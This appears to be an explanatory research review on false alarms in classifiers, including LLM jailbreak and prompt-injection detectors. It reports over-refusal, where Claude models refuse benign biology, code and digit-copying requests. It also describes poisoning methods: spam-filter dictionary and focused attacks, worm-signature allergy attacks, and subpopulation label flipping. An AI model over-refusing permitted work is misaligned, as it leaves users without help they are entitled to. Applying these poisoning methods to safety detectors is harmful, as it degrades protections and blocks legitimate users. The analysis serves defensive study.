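Here wⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. Coefficient retention is the smallest share of its weight that the feature keeps when any one dataset is left out. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 without one particular dataset, but stays at 1.8 or above when any other is left out, its retention is 0.03. A negative value means that, without some dataset, the feature counts as evidence for the other label.

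Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama, compared with 44% for Google's Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff: for Llama, it ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so an operator who only compared those frequencies would have trusted them. One of the six had a retention of 0.03.

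A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly identifies that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is removed. The measure shows which features depend on a single source, but someone still has to read the prompts to see why.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 96.6% with the autoencoder's features and 89.1% with the raw activations. A detector could therefore easily get the information it would need for this kind of shortcut, though it might not use all of it.

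Fomin then tried seven standard fixes, including giving some examples more weight, balancing the two labels, deleting the shortcut features, and adversarial training, which discourages a model from encoding the source of a prompt. The overall results changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points, so none came close to closing the gap. He doesn't claim to have tried every setting.

The worst of the seven removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of prompt injections and fell by 34.4 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to help identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

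When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector, its AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated for them. He therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests, though the gap itself is well supported.

### Harmless text that looks harmful

Leaving out a dataset shows that a detector depends on its sources, but not which harmless inputs it will block. To find those inputs, researchers write harmless prompts that contain suspicious features. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes one widely used collection, XSTest, as 250 safe prompts that look unsafe on the surface. Current chatbots rarely refuse these prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of them. It also found that Anthropic's classifier for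 Claude Opus 5 blocked 1.2% of them, but 17.4% of the prompts in a harder collection, OR-Bench-Hard.

Separate detectors also look better on XSTest than on newer tests. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 open detectors with their own. WildGuard scored highest on XSTest, with an F1 of 94.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts like how to kill a mosquito, WildGuard raised false alarms on 23%. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian raised them on 72%, Llama Guard 4 on 7%, and the researchers' detector on 12%.

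Lek and colleagues also fed XSTest prompts to the detectors a piece at a time. Several detectors jumped from a low score to near certainty as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared. In variants of one prompt about credit card details, moving that phrase elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the classification.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a similar test for prompt-injection detectors, called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in collections of attacks and harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed words with no real connection to attacks, which left words such as "ignore". The language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these words, and people checked that they were safe. A detector should let through, for example, a programmer's question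 about whether to ignore a warning.

The results below show each system's false alarms on NotInject and the share of attacks it caught on two other test sets. GPT-4o and Llama-2-chat are general language models that Li and Liu asked to act as detectors.

| System | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% |
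| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama-2-chat | 23.6% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu) | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 28.3% |

PromptGuard flagged 336 of the 339 harmless sentences, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless text. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one, but it also missed most attacks, and a detector that rarely flags anything will have few false positives. ProtectAI v2's false positive rate depends heavily on the choice of harmless text. When Fomin tested it on ordinary harmless prompts, it flagged 4.2% of them, about a tenth of its rate on NotInject.

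Li and Liu also created a false-alarm problem by accident while training InjecGuard. Their attack data contained few examples in formats such as CSV files, so they had a language model write 435 more across 17 formats, about 0.6% of the final training set. Detection of attacks improved, and false alarms on ordinary harmless text fell from 21.5% to 18.6%, but false alarms on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. Some of that rise may be chance variation between training runs, but an operator who tested only ordinary text would have missed it and concluded that the new data had only improved the detector. Li and Liu reduced the NotInject rate to 12.7% by retraining with 1,000 extra harmless texts containing words that the detector had wrongly learned to associate with attacks.

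The problem persists in newer detectors. In 2026, Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian raised more false alarms on NotInject as the number of suspicious words in a sentence grew, while their own detector raised none.

### Shortcut, threshold or policy

Companies publish few figures on how often their safeguards block legitimate users. Anthropic reports improvements for its Fable models as relative changes, which don't show how many people the safeguards still block. Outside researchers have measured absolute refusal rates, sometimes while studying something else.

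In biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of requests in its benign category. The figure covers only 12 prompts, each tried five times, but models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused less than 1% of the benchmark's prompts under the same conditions, including its borderline and riskier ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen stand-ins for biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of 100 benign ones and 57 of 100 toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 benign ones and 71 toxins, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

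*GlobeBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to simulate environments, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of its items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. Some of the items may have deserved a refusal, so these figures are not false positive rates.

A developer can also cause false alarms by setting a cautious threshold, so none of these rates shows by itself that a model learned a spurious association. When Fomin ran his detector at a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts and caught 71.2% of jailbreaks. At 0.9, it flagged 3.7% and caught 59.5%. The detector's scores were the same at both thresholds.

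A shortcut changes the scores themselves. In the airline example, a slightly suspicious but harmless question gets a probability of 79% because it contains the airline's name. Suppose a real attack without the name gets 70%. A threshold of 80% lets both through, and any threshold low enough to block the attack also blocks the question. The operator has to change the model or its training data.

The developer may also have decided to treat a whole subject as risky, as Anthropic did with biology in June 2026. To a user, such a policy looks the same as a shortcut based on subject. The *BioFirewall* results fit a cautious policy fairly well, since both models that refused did so more often for toxins than for benign sequences. They would also fit a detector that had learned to react to some feature more common in toxins.

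A better test is to change a feature that shouldn't matter and keep the rest of the request the same. In September 2026, Desyatirikov came close to this in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, while looking for hidden statistical marks in Claude's output. He gave Fable 5.1 a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without spaces, then pick a fruit from a list. The system refused 44% of these requests, but none when he gave it the same number without spaces. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 never refused the version with spaces.

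Refusals also depended on the number's length and content. Fable 5.1 refused 0.1% of requests with 25 spaced digits but 48% with 28. The forty-digit numbers differed only in the last digit, yet some drew more than twice as many refusals as others. The two versions weren't perfectly matched, because one asked the model to remove spaces and the other only to copy the number.

A strict threshold may have contributed to the refusals, but something about the spaced digits must have raised the score, since picking a fruit isn't a dangerous subject. Attackers sometimes break up text to get it past filters, so the safeguard may have learned from real attacks that long, spaced-out strings are suspicious. Anthropic may instead have written a rule against them. It's impossible to tell which from the refusals alone.

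## Spam filters and malware detectors turned against harmless messages and files

An attacker can make a spam filter block harmless messages by sending it mail. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how this works in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on the mail its staff receive.

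The attacker in their study controls only the body of each message, not the headers, and can't choose its label. The filter is trained on every attack message as spam. This is realistic because the messages really are spam, and a careful employee sorting the training mail by hand would label them the same way. The attacker can still choose the words in the messages, and so decide which words appear in the spam the filter trains on. Huang and colleagues' attack on a jailbreak detector works under the same constraint.

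### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes gives each word a raw score between 0 and 1, based on how often the word appears in the two kinds of training mail:

P(w) = a / (a + b)

Here *a* is the share of spam messages that contain the word *w*, and *b* is the share of legitimate messages that do. A word gets a score of 1 if it appears only in spam and 0.5 if it is equally common in both. Unlike logistic regression, SpamBayes scores each word separately, so the other words in an attack don't slow the rise in a name's score.

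One or two messages are weak evidence about a word, so SpamBayes pulls the score of a rare word towards a starting value *x*:

f(w) = (k·x + n·P(w)) / (k + n)

In this formula, *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *k* is the weight given to the starting value, measured in messages.

Suppose a company's training mail has 2,500 spam messages and 2,500 legitimate ones, and a certain supplier's name appears in ten of the legitimate messages and in no spam. With *k* = 1 and *x* = 0.5, the name scores 0.05. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages that contain the name. The name now appears in 3.8% of the spam and 0.4% of the legitimate mail, so its score rises to 0.90. Ten attack messages would have raised the score to 0.5, where the name no longer counts in the supplier's favour.

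A common word's score is much harder to change. If a word appears in 1,000 of the legitimate messages and 500 of the spam messages, the same 100 attack messages raise its score only from 0.33 to 0.37.

To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling independent tests:

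I = (1 + H − S) / 2

H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w))

Here χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom for each word, and S is computed like H but with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). High word scores push H towards 1 and S towards 0, so the message score I approaches 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" if I is in between.

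A legitimate message in which ten words count, each with a score of 0.1, has a message score of almost zero. If an attack raises three of those words to 0.9, the message score becomes 0.14 and the filter still delivers it to the inbox. With five words raised, the evidence for and against spam is equal and the score is 0.5. With eight, the score is 0.97 and the filter labels the message spam. If a message starts closer to the threshold, the attack needs to raise fewer words.

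### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Raising one word's spam score never lowers a message's spam score and barely changes the scores of other words. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore put as many words as possible into every attack message. Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack. The attack makes the filter block so much legitimate mail that the victim either switches the filter off or has to search the spam folder for lost messages, and so sees the attacker's advertisements.

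The researchers tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built from Enron's mail with spam added. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. These words included slang and common misspellings.

With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The English dictionary did less damage, presumably because real mail contains many words that no dictionary lists. The researchers also simulated an ideal attack containing every word in the victim's mail, and the filter soon labeled all legitimate mail as spam.

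The 1% figure is a share of messages, though, and the attack messages are enormous. A Usenet attack that made up 2% of the messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that people are more likely to notice the number of messages. An operator who tracked message sizes would probably notice the attack at once.

In a focused attack, the attacker wants to block one expected message, or one type of message, without affecting other mail. In the paper's example, a contractor who doesn't want a customer to receive competing bids sends the customer spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. When the real bids arrive, the filter treats those names as signs of spam. Business correspondence often follows a template, which makes the words easier to guess.

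To test this, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated an attacker who correctly guesses each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed, the filter's label changed for 60% of the targets. An attacker who knew most of the words could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. The paper describes 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.

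A smaller attack, with 100 messages and half the words guessed, caused the target to be misclassified 32% of the time. Those messages made up about 2% of the whole training set. The paper gives no figure for the focused attack at 1%, so the two attacks can't be compared at the same rate. The results also measure damage only to the targets, not to other legitimate mail that uses the same names.

### Why Reject On Negative Impact stopped only one of them

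Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much each new message would harm the filter before the filter learns from it. They drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail the filter already had. They trained SpamBayes on the 20 messages, then again with the new message added, and compared the errors on the 50 test messages. After five repetitions, they rejected the new message if it had caused too many extra errors on average.

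This defense caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Adding an attack message to the training set reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter labeled correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4, so a cutoff between the two values separated them. The small training set makes attacks easier to detect, because one message among 21 has a large effect that would be too small to notice among 10,000. But it also makes ordinary spam look harmful, and the researchers describe the experiment as preliminary.

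A reader of the SpamBayes mailing list suggested implementing RONI against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained a filter by hand.

RONI failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the mail used for testing may contain nothing like it. In the supplier example, ten of 5,000 messages contain the supplier's name, so a random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including even one. If it did, losing that message would add only one error, far below the 4.4 that ordinary spam can cause. An operator could make the test more sensitive by collecting more messages about the supplier, but would first have to suspect that somebody was targeting that supplier.

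The researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds. They trained the filter on half of the mail and used the other half to choose thresholds that separated spam from legitimate messages. They hoped that an attack would raise all scores together and leave their order intact. Against the dictionary attack, the new thresholds kept legitimate mail from being labeled spam, although a moderate amount was still labeled "unsure". But the filter also labeled almost all spam "unsure", even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Users would have had to sort that mail themselves, which is much of what the attacker wanted.

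### Worm signatures that block normal traffic

Researchers found a similar weakness in systems that protect networks from worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. A network can filter out a worm with a signature, a pattern of bytes that appears in the worm's traffic. People wrote most signatures by hand, which was too slow for fast-spreading worms, so researchers built systems to generate them automatically. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) described one of the earliest.

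These generators collect suspicious-looking traffic and extract byte patterns that recur in it. More advanced ones, such as Polygraph, also compare the patterns with a pool of harmless traffic. The resulting signature works like a detector that determines which traffic to block. Its accuracy depends on the suspicious traffic, all of which comes from outsiders.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, define an allergy attack as manipulating a signature generator so that its false alarms cut off the network it is supposed to protect. Autograph, for example, treats a computer as suspicious if it scans the network for other machines, and then collects what that computer sends. An attacker can scan the network and then send traffic that resembles ordinary requests. Autograph extracts the patterns that these requests share, and the filter begins to block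 legitimate users who send similar requests.

Unlike the spam attacks, this one depends on wrong labels. The requests are harmless, but they enter the suspicious pool because of who sent them. This crude rule for choosing training data makes label flipping possible without the attacker changing any labels directly.

One defence is to check each new signature against stored examples of normal traffic and discard it if it would block them. In *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) argue that this check fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they devise two attacks that evade it. In their experiments with Polygraph and another generator, Hamsa, the attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. The check has a weakness similar to RONI's, because it can protect only the kinds of harmless traffic that the operator has already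 stored. Polygraph deliberately uses old traffic, which is less likely to contain the new worm but also lacks any harmless requests that have become common since.

Other attacks on these generators mainly aimed to make them miss worms. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) used irrelevant features, called red herrings, to make the generator learn signatures that real worms could evade. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) used misleading extra traffic for the same purpose.

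Newsome and colleagues also describe a correlated outlier attack, which can produce false alarms even when every training label is correct. They analyse it for a version of Polygraph that divides each feature's frequency in worm samples by its frequency in harmless traffic. Polygraph then scores a piece of traffic by multiplying the ratios of its features. The attacker chooses features that normally occur together in one kind of harmless request and puts only some of them in each copy of the worm.

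Suppose ten such features appear together in 5% of harmless traffic, and each copy of the worm contains three of them at random. Each feature then appears in 30% of worm samples, a ratio of 6. A harmless request with all ten features scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A copy of the worm scores 6³, or 216, multiplied by the ratio for the features it needs to work. The harmless request scores higher than the worm unless those necessary features appear in fewer than about one in 280,000 harmless requests.

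No threshold can then catch the worm without also blocking those requests. The operator has to accept either the false alarms or the worm, and Newsome and colleagues expect most sites to tolerate the worm. They point out that an attacker could also choose the features to block one type of harmless traffic, which would be a subpopulation attack in the terms Jagielski and colleagues later used.

The same idea could work on email. If spammers used phrases typical of job offers, a filter that learned from their messages might start to block real offers. A user who saw the danger might hesitate to mark such messages as spam. Newsome and colleagues didn't test this on a spam filter, and Nelson and colleagues note that some of the Newsome group's assumptions don't fit SpamBayes. The Newsome analysis uses only features that point towards the harmful label, while SpamBayes also counts words that point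 towards legitimate mail, and a real job offer contains many of these.

### How false verdicts spread between antivirus vendors

Antivirus vendors have faced false alarms that somebody caused on purpose, although in the best-documented case the vendors copied each other's mistakes. VirusTotal runs each submitted file through many vendors' scanners and shares the results. A vendor can use these results as a starting point for its own analysis or just adopt them.

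*On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky Lab's website Securelist, explains why antivirus vendors were tempted to adopt other vendors' verdicts. Computer magazines ranked products by running them on hundreds of thousands of files, far too many for the testers to check, so the testers often classified a file by the majority verdict of the scanners. If several products wrongly flagged a clean file, a product that correctly let it through would look worse.

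A German computer magazine tested how widespread this was by creating a clean file, asking Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploading it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then repeated the experiment for a press event in Moscow in January 2010. Its staff created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files.

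Copying probably doesn't explain all of these detections. Kaspersky's own account says that some may have come from aggressive heuristics, general rules for spotting suspicious files. The ten files without a false detection could have shown how common this was, but the account doesn't say whether anyone flagged them. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from the rival company ESET, adds that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files. ESET didn't flag any of them. Researchers from both companies later co-wrote Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, agreeing that such errors distort product tests and that VirusTotal wasn't at fault.

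These copied verdicts also spread false alarms, but they are not evidence that a detector learned a spurious association. A vendor can copy a verdict by adding that one file to its malware list, without changing how its scanner treats other clean files. The ten files needed no surface feature in common, because vendors could flag them based on Kaspersky's verdict alone. A classifier trained with copied verdicts as labels could learn a spurious association, but the experiment didn't test that.

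### Doctored files and the allegations against Kaspersky

Five years later, Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, reported for Reuters that two former Kaspersky employees, who asked for anonymity, accused the company of secretly tricking competitors into flagging harmless files. They said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller rivals he felt were copying his software.

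iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, which carries the full Reuters report, describes the alleged method. Engineers would take a common piece of legitimate software, insert malicious code, and send the altered file to VirusTotal anonymously. Rivals' products would flag it, and if it was similar enough to the original, they might flag the original too. According to the former employees, this went on for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

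Kaspersky denied the allegations, saying it had "never conducted any secret campaign" of this kind and that such actions would be unethical. It said it had also been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party manipulated its products into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. *Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors* reports the company's statement that the 2010 experiment happened only once and couldn't have caused false alarms for users, because the files were useless as well as harmless. Krebs on Security (2015) reports that the chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, said both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted others' verdicts, which is different from trying to damage customers' computers.

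Other vendors confirmed that somebody had sent them doctored files. Dennis Batchelder, who directed anti-malware research at Microsoft, recalled that in March 2013 many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus had quarantined printer software. He took about six hours to find the cause, a legitimate file into which someone had inserted bad code. Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer said that bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four a year for about four years, ending in early 2013.

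None of these companies identified the attacker. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted to have fun at the industry's expense, and Batchelder told his staff not to try to find out who was responsible. iTnews states that Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on the printer software. There is good evidence that the attacks happened, but the claim that Kaspersky carried them out rests on two anonymous sources.

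*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), presented at an industry conference well before the allegations appeared, described what Microsoft had found. Between 6 March and 12 April 2013, Microsoft received about 300 clean files into which somebody had inserted fragments of malware signatures. From late April, it received about 2,000 more files that contained only junk, apparently designed to probe for weaknesses in its signatures. In 2015, Batchelder spoke of hundreds and eventually thousands of altered good files, a total that may include the junk files.

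The presentation also explains how a doctored file could cause a false alarm on the original. Microsoft's automated system treated the inserted fragments as a sign of disguised malware and generated a signature. Sometimes it based the signature on a clean part of the file, so the signature also matched the original. A partner company that had copied one of Microsoft's signatures got the same false alarm.

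In these cases, unlike in the 2010 experiment, the error carried over from one file to another. As in the allergy attack, the system turned harmless content into a signature. But it took the signature from bytes in a doctored file rather than learning it from a skewed pattern across many labeled examples, which is how the airline's name became a sign of harm.

Microsoft searched three months of its records for signs that an attacker had used its products to cause targeted false alarms. It found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. Two of the crafted files had also ended up in a test set used by AV-Test, which evaluates antivirus products, so a vendor that correctly ignored them could have lost points for missing malware.

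Microsoft changed its system to recognise clean files with inserted fragments and to use narrower signatures for them. It also changed its automation so that detections by other vendors no longer counted as evidence that a file was malware, and it asked companies that share samples to state where the samples came from. By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because vendors had grown less willing to trust each other's verdicts.

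## Subpopulation poisoning of image, census and review classifiers

The attacks on SpamBayes and Polygraph exploited the way each system scored words or bytes. Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't need such a weakness. It relies mainly on flipping labels within one group. They presented a short version at a workshop in 2019 and the full study at a security conference in 2021.

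The researchers tested subpopulation poisoning on classifiers of census records and film reviews as well as images. Summaries sometimes present it as an attack on image classifiers, perhaps because its most striking result involves photographs. NIST notes that researchers had tested nearly all the other targeted attacks it lists only on images.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker can add training examples but can't change or delete existing ones, and can't alter the inputs that people later send to the model. They never see the developer's training set or the finished model's parameters, but they have an auxiliary dataset of separate labeled examples from the same source as the training set, and enough computing power to train a similar model. They also know the developer's loss function and, in all but one experiment, the model's architecture. In *Poisoning attacks*,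 lecture notes that cover their own study, Severi and Oprea (2021) call this a gray-box setting because the attacker knows only some things about the system.

Anyone can download film reviews, so an auxiliary dataset of them is easy to get. It would be harder to get one for a chatbot's detector if the training data came from private conversations. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a good generative model could produce the missing examples, but they didn't test this.

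The attacker also chooses the labels, as people can when they report a message as spam. Someone who submits collected attacks to an operator couldn't use this method against a detector, because the method needs harmless examples labeled "harmful", and the operator's check should reject those.

### Target and collateral damage

The filter function F marks members of the target group with a 1 and everything else with a 0. If f is the model trained on clean data, and fₚ is the model trained on the same data plus the poisons, the two kinds of damage are:

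target damage = E[1(fₚ(x) ≠ y) − 1(f(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 1]

collateral damage = E[1(fₚ(x) ≠ y) − 1(f(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 0]

Here x is an input and y is its correct label. 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over inputs. The condition after the vertical bar limits the average to inputs inside or outside the group.

Suppose a test set of 10,000 inputs includes 100 from the target group. The clean model gets 10 of the 100 wrong and the poisoned model gets 70 wrong, so the target damage is 60 percentage points. Among the other 9,900 inputs, errors rise from 1,000 to 1,099, so the collateral damage is 1 percentage point. The attack causes more new errors outside the group (99) than inside it (60), even though the percentages make it look precise.

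Jagielski and colleagues measured both kinds of damage on test inputs that neither the attacker nor the model had seen, so a network that only memorised the poisoned examples would show almost no target damage.

### FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch

An attacker who already has a group in mind can use FeatureMatch, which selects every example with certain annotations. In a census dataset, the columns can serve as annotations. One filter from the 2019 workshop paper by Jagielski and colleagues selects records whose race is "black" and whose gender is "male". With photographs, the attacker might have to annotate by hand, for example by noting the colour of every car. The full study also counts an earlier attack on machine translation as FeatureMatch, since it targeted every sentence containing a chosen word. The airline in the running example would be a FeatureMatch group.

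ClusterMatch instead groups examples by how a model represents them. The attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the developer's model, on the auxiliary dataset, then runs the auxiliary examples through it and records its internal representation of each one. The attacker uses principal component analysis to compress each representation to a few numbers (ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments) and k-means to sort the examples into 100 clusters. The attacker then picks one cluster, and the filter returns 1 for any input whose compressed representation is closest to that cluster's centre.

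The clusters may not match any category a person would name. In photographs of faces, Jagielski and colleagues found one cluster of mostly older white men and another that mixed bearded men, darker-skinned men and possibly some white men in poor light. An attacker might have to look through several clusters to find one that suits their purpose and is easy to damage.

The damage depends heavily on the representation used to form the clusters. On one image classifier, average target damage in the five worst-hit groups was 18.7% with clusters based on raw pixels and 32.7% with clusters based on the network's last layer. The network already processes images that are close together in its last layer similarly, so a change in how it classifies some of them is more likely to carry over to the rest.

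A poor choice of group also increases the collateral damage. The workshop paper illustrates this with a classifier that separates two classes by a straight line. Shifting the line slightly can misclassify some groups while affecting almost no other points. For other groups, any straight line that misclassifies them also misclassifies many other points.

### Adding the flipped examples

Once the attacker has a filter, label flipping is simple. The attacker draws enough members of the group from the auxiliary dataset to reach the chosen α, the poisoning rate relative to the group, and gives them all the wrong label that maximizes the loss on the poisons. There is only one wrong label to use when the task has two classes, but there are nine to choose from on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

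The filter keeps collateral damage low because a model that can distinguish the group from the rest of the data can learn the wrong label for that group alone.

For images, the attacker can also adjust the pixels. Jagielski and colleagues tried two methods that modify flipped examples so that training on them harms the target group more. One uses influence functions, which estimate how changing one training example would affect the trained model's loss on other inputs. The estimate uses the curvature of the loss, which is slow to compute. The other, gradient optimisation, ignores the curvature and treats training on the poisons as a single step.

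They compared the methods on ten groups of faces at α = 1. When the developer trained only the last layer of the network, plain label flipping caused 8.4% target damage on average, gradient optimisation 15.5%, and influence functions 38.6%. Gradient optimisation took about 40 seconds per attack and influence functions 5.4 hours. When the developer trained the whole network, gradient optimisation caused less damage than plain flipping (18.2% compared with 23.5%), and influence functions were too slow to finish. They didn't try gradient optimisation or influence functions on text or tables, where the attacker can't change a word or a category by a tiny amount.

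### Results on four datasets

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and the developer's model trained on 25,000 of them. On UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, the model classified faces by gender after training on 7,000 images. On the IMDB dataset, it labeled film reviews positive or negative after training on 12,500. On UCI Adult, it used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

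The researchers attacked a small and a large model for every dataset except UCI Adult. For UTKFace and IMDB, "small" means retraining only the final part of an existing network, while "large" means retraining all of it. For CIFAR-10, the small model was a modestly sized network trained from scratch.

The results below are for ClusterMatch and plain label flipping at α = 1, where the attacker adds one flipped example for each example already in the group. Collateral damage is averaged over attacks on the five worst-hit groups.

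| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Target damage, worst group | Mean of worst five | Mean of worst ten | Collateral damage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, small | 80.3% | 34.8% | 32.7% | 29.7% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 86.3% | 73.8% | 61.6% | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| UTKFace, small | 84.6% | 22.2% | 13.2% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| UTKFace, large | 96.3% | 50.0% | 38.5% | 32.9% | 2.9% |
| UCI Adult | 83.7% | 37.5% | 34.3% | 24.0% | 1.4% |
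| IMDB, small | 88.9% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% | −0.3% |
| IMDB, large | 91.3% | 20.4% | 12.9% | 8.0% | 0.5% |

The highest figure, 74% on one CIFAR-10 group, took 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the training set. On UTKFace, 29 poisoned photographs raised the error on one group by 50 percentage points.

These are the worst-affected groups, so the damage to a typical group would be smaller. In the separate comparison of optimised poisons, plain label flipping caused average target damage of 23.5% across ten UTKFace groups with the large model, compared with 32.9% for the worst ten here. Choosing groups by measured damage also favours those that did badly by chance. A UTKFace group with 29 training photographs would have about 25 in the test set, so each extra error would add four percentage points to its measured damage.

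An attacker who wants to harm one particular company can't choose whichever group turns out to be most vulnerable. The tables are more relevant to an attacker willing to damage any of 100 groups, but that attacker would still have to predict which group was vulnerable before sending the poisons.

### Errors outside the target

The collateral damage was typically around 1.5%, and the highest average was 2.9%, for UTKFace with the large model. These percentages are far below the target damage of 40% or 60%, but they apply to many more inputs, so they can amount to more errors. The five worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups had about 181 training images each on average, which suggests about 72 in a test set of 10,000. With the large model, the target damage of 61.6% would mean about 44 new errors inside a group of that size, and the collateral damage of 1.3% would mean about 129 outside it.

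The poisons may not have caused all of those 129 errors. Two networks trained on the same data can make different mistakes, and the small IMDB model's accuracy outside the target group rose slightly after the attack. If the poisons did cause most of the errors outside the target group, though, the attack would be easier to notice than it appears from the percentages, because overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 would fall by about 1.7 percentage points, several times more than the target group alone could account for.

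### The weaker results on reviews

The attack did much less damage to the review classifiers. With the small model, the worst-hit group lost 4.9 percentage points at α = 1 and 20.3 at α = 2. With the large model, the worst-hit group lost 50.6 points at α = 2, and the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 30.3. For a group of about 130 reviews, α = 2 means adding about 260 poisoned reviews, roughly 2% of the training set.

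The comparison with images probably slightly understates the attack's worst-case effect on IMDB reviews. To save computing time, Jagielski and colleagues tested only a sample of the IMDB clusters, chosen to include high, medium and low model confidence. The worst result from a few clusters will usually be less severe than the worst from 100.

But the difference may also be real, because a favourable review labeled "negative" still contains words of praise, which the model learns to associate with positive reviews from thousands of correctly labeled examples. The same effect slowed the rise of the airline's weight in logistic regression once other words could identify the planted attacks. If it explains the IMDB results, a false label should work best on texts that don't resemble much else in the training set.

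These reviews are the study's only text data, and the researchers attacked them only with ClusterMatch. They never tested an attack on a group of texts that share a name or subject, which an attacker would need to make a detector block questions about an airline.

### Groups with a name

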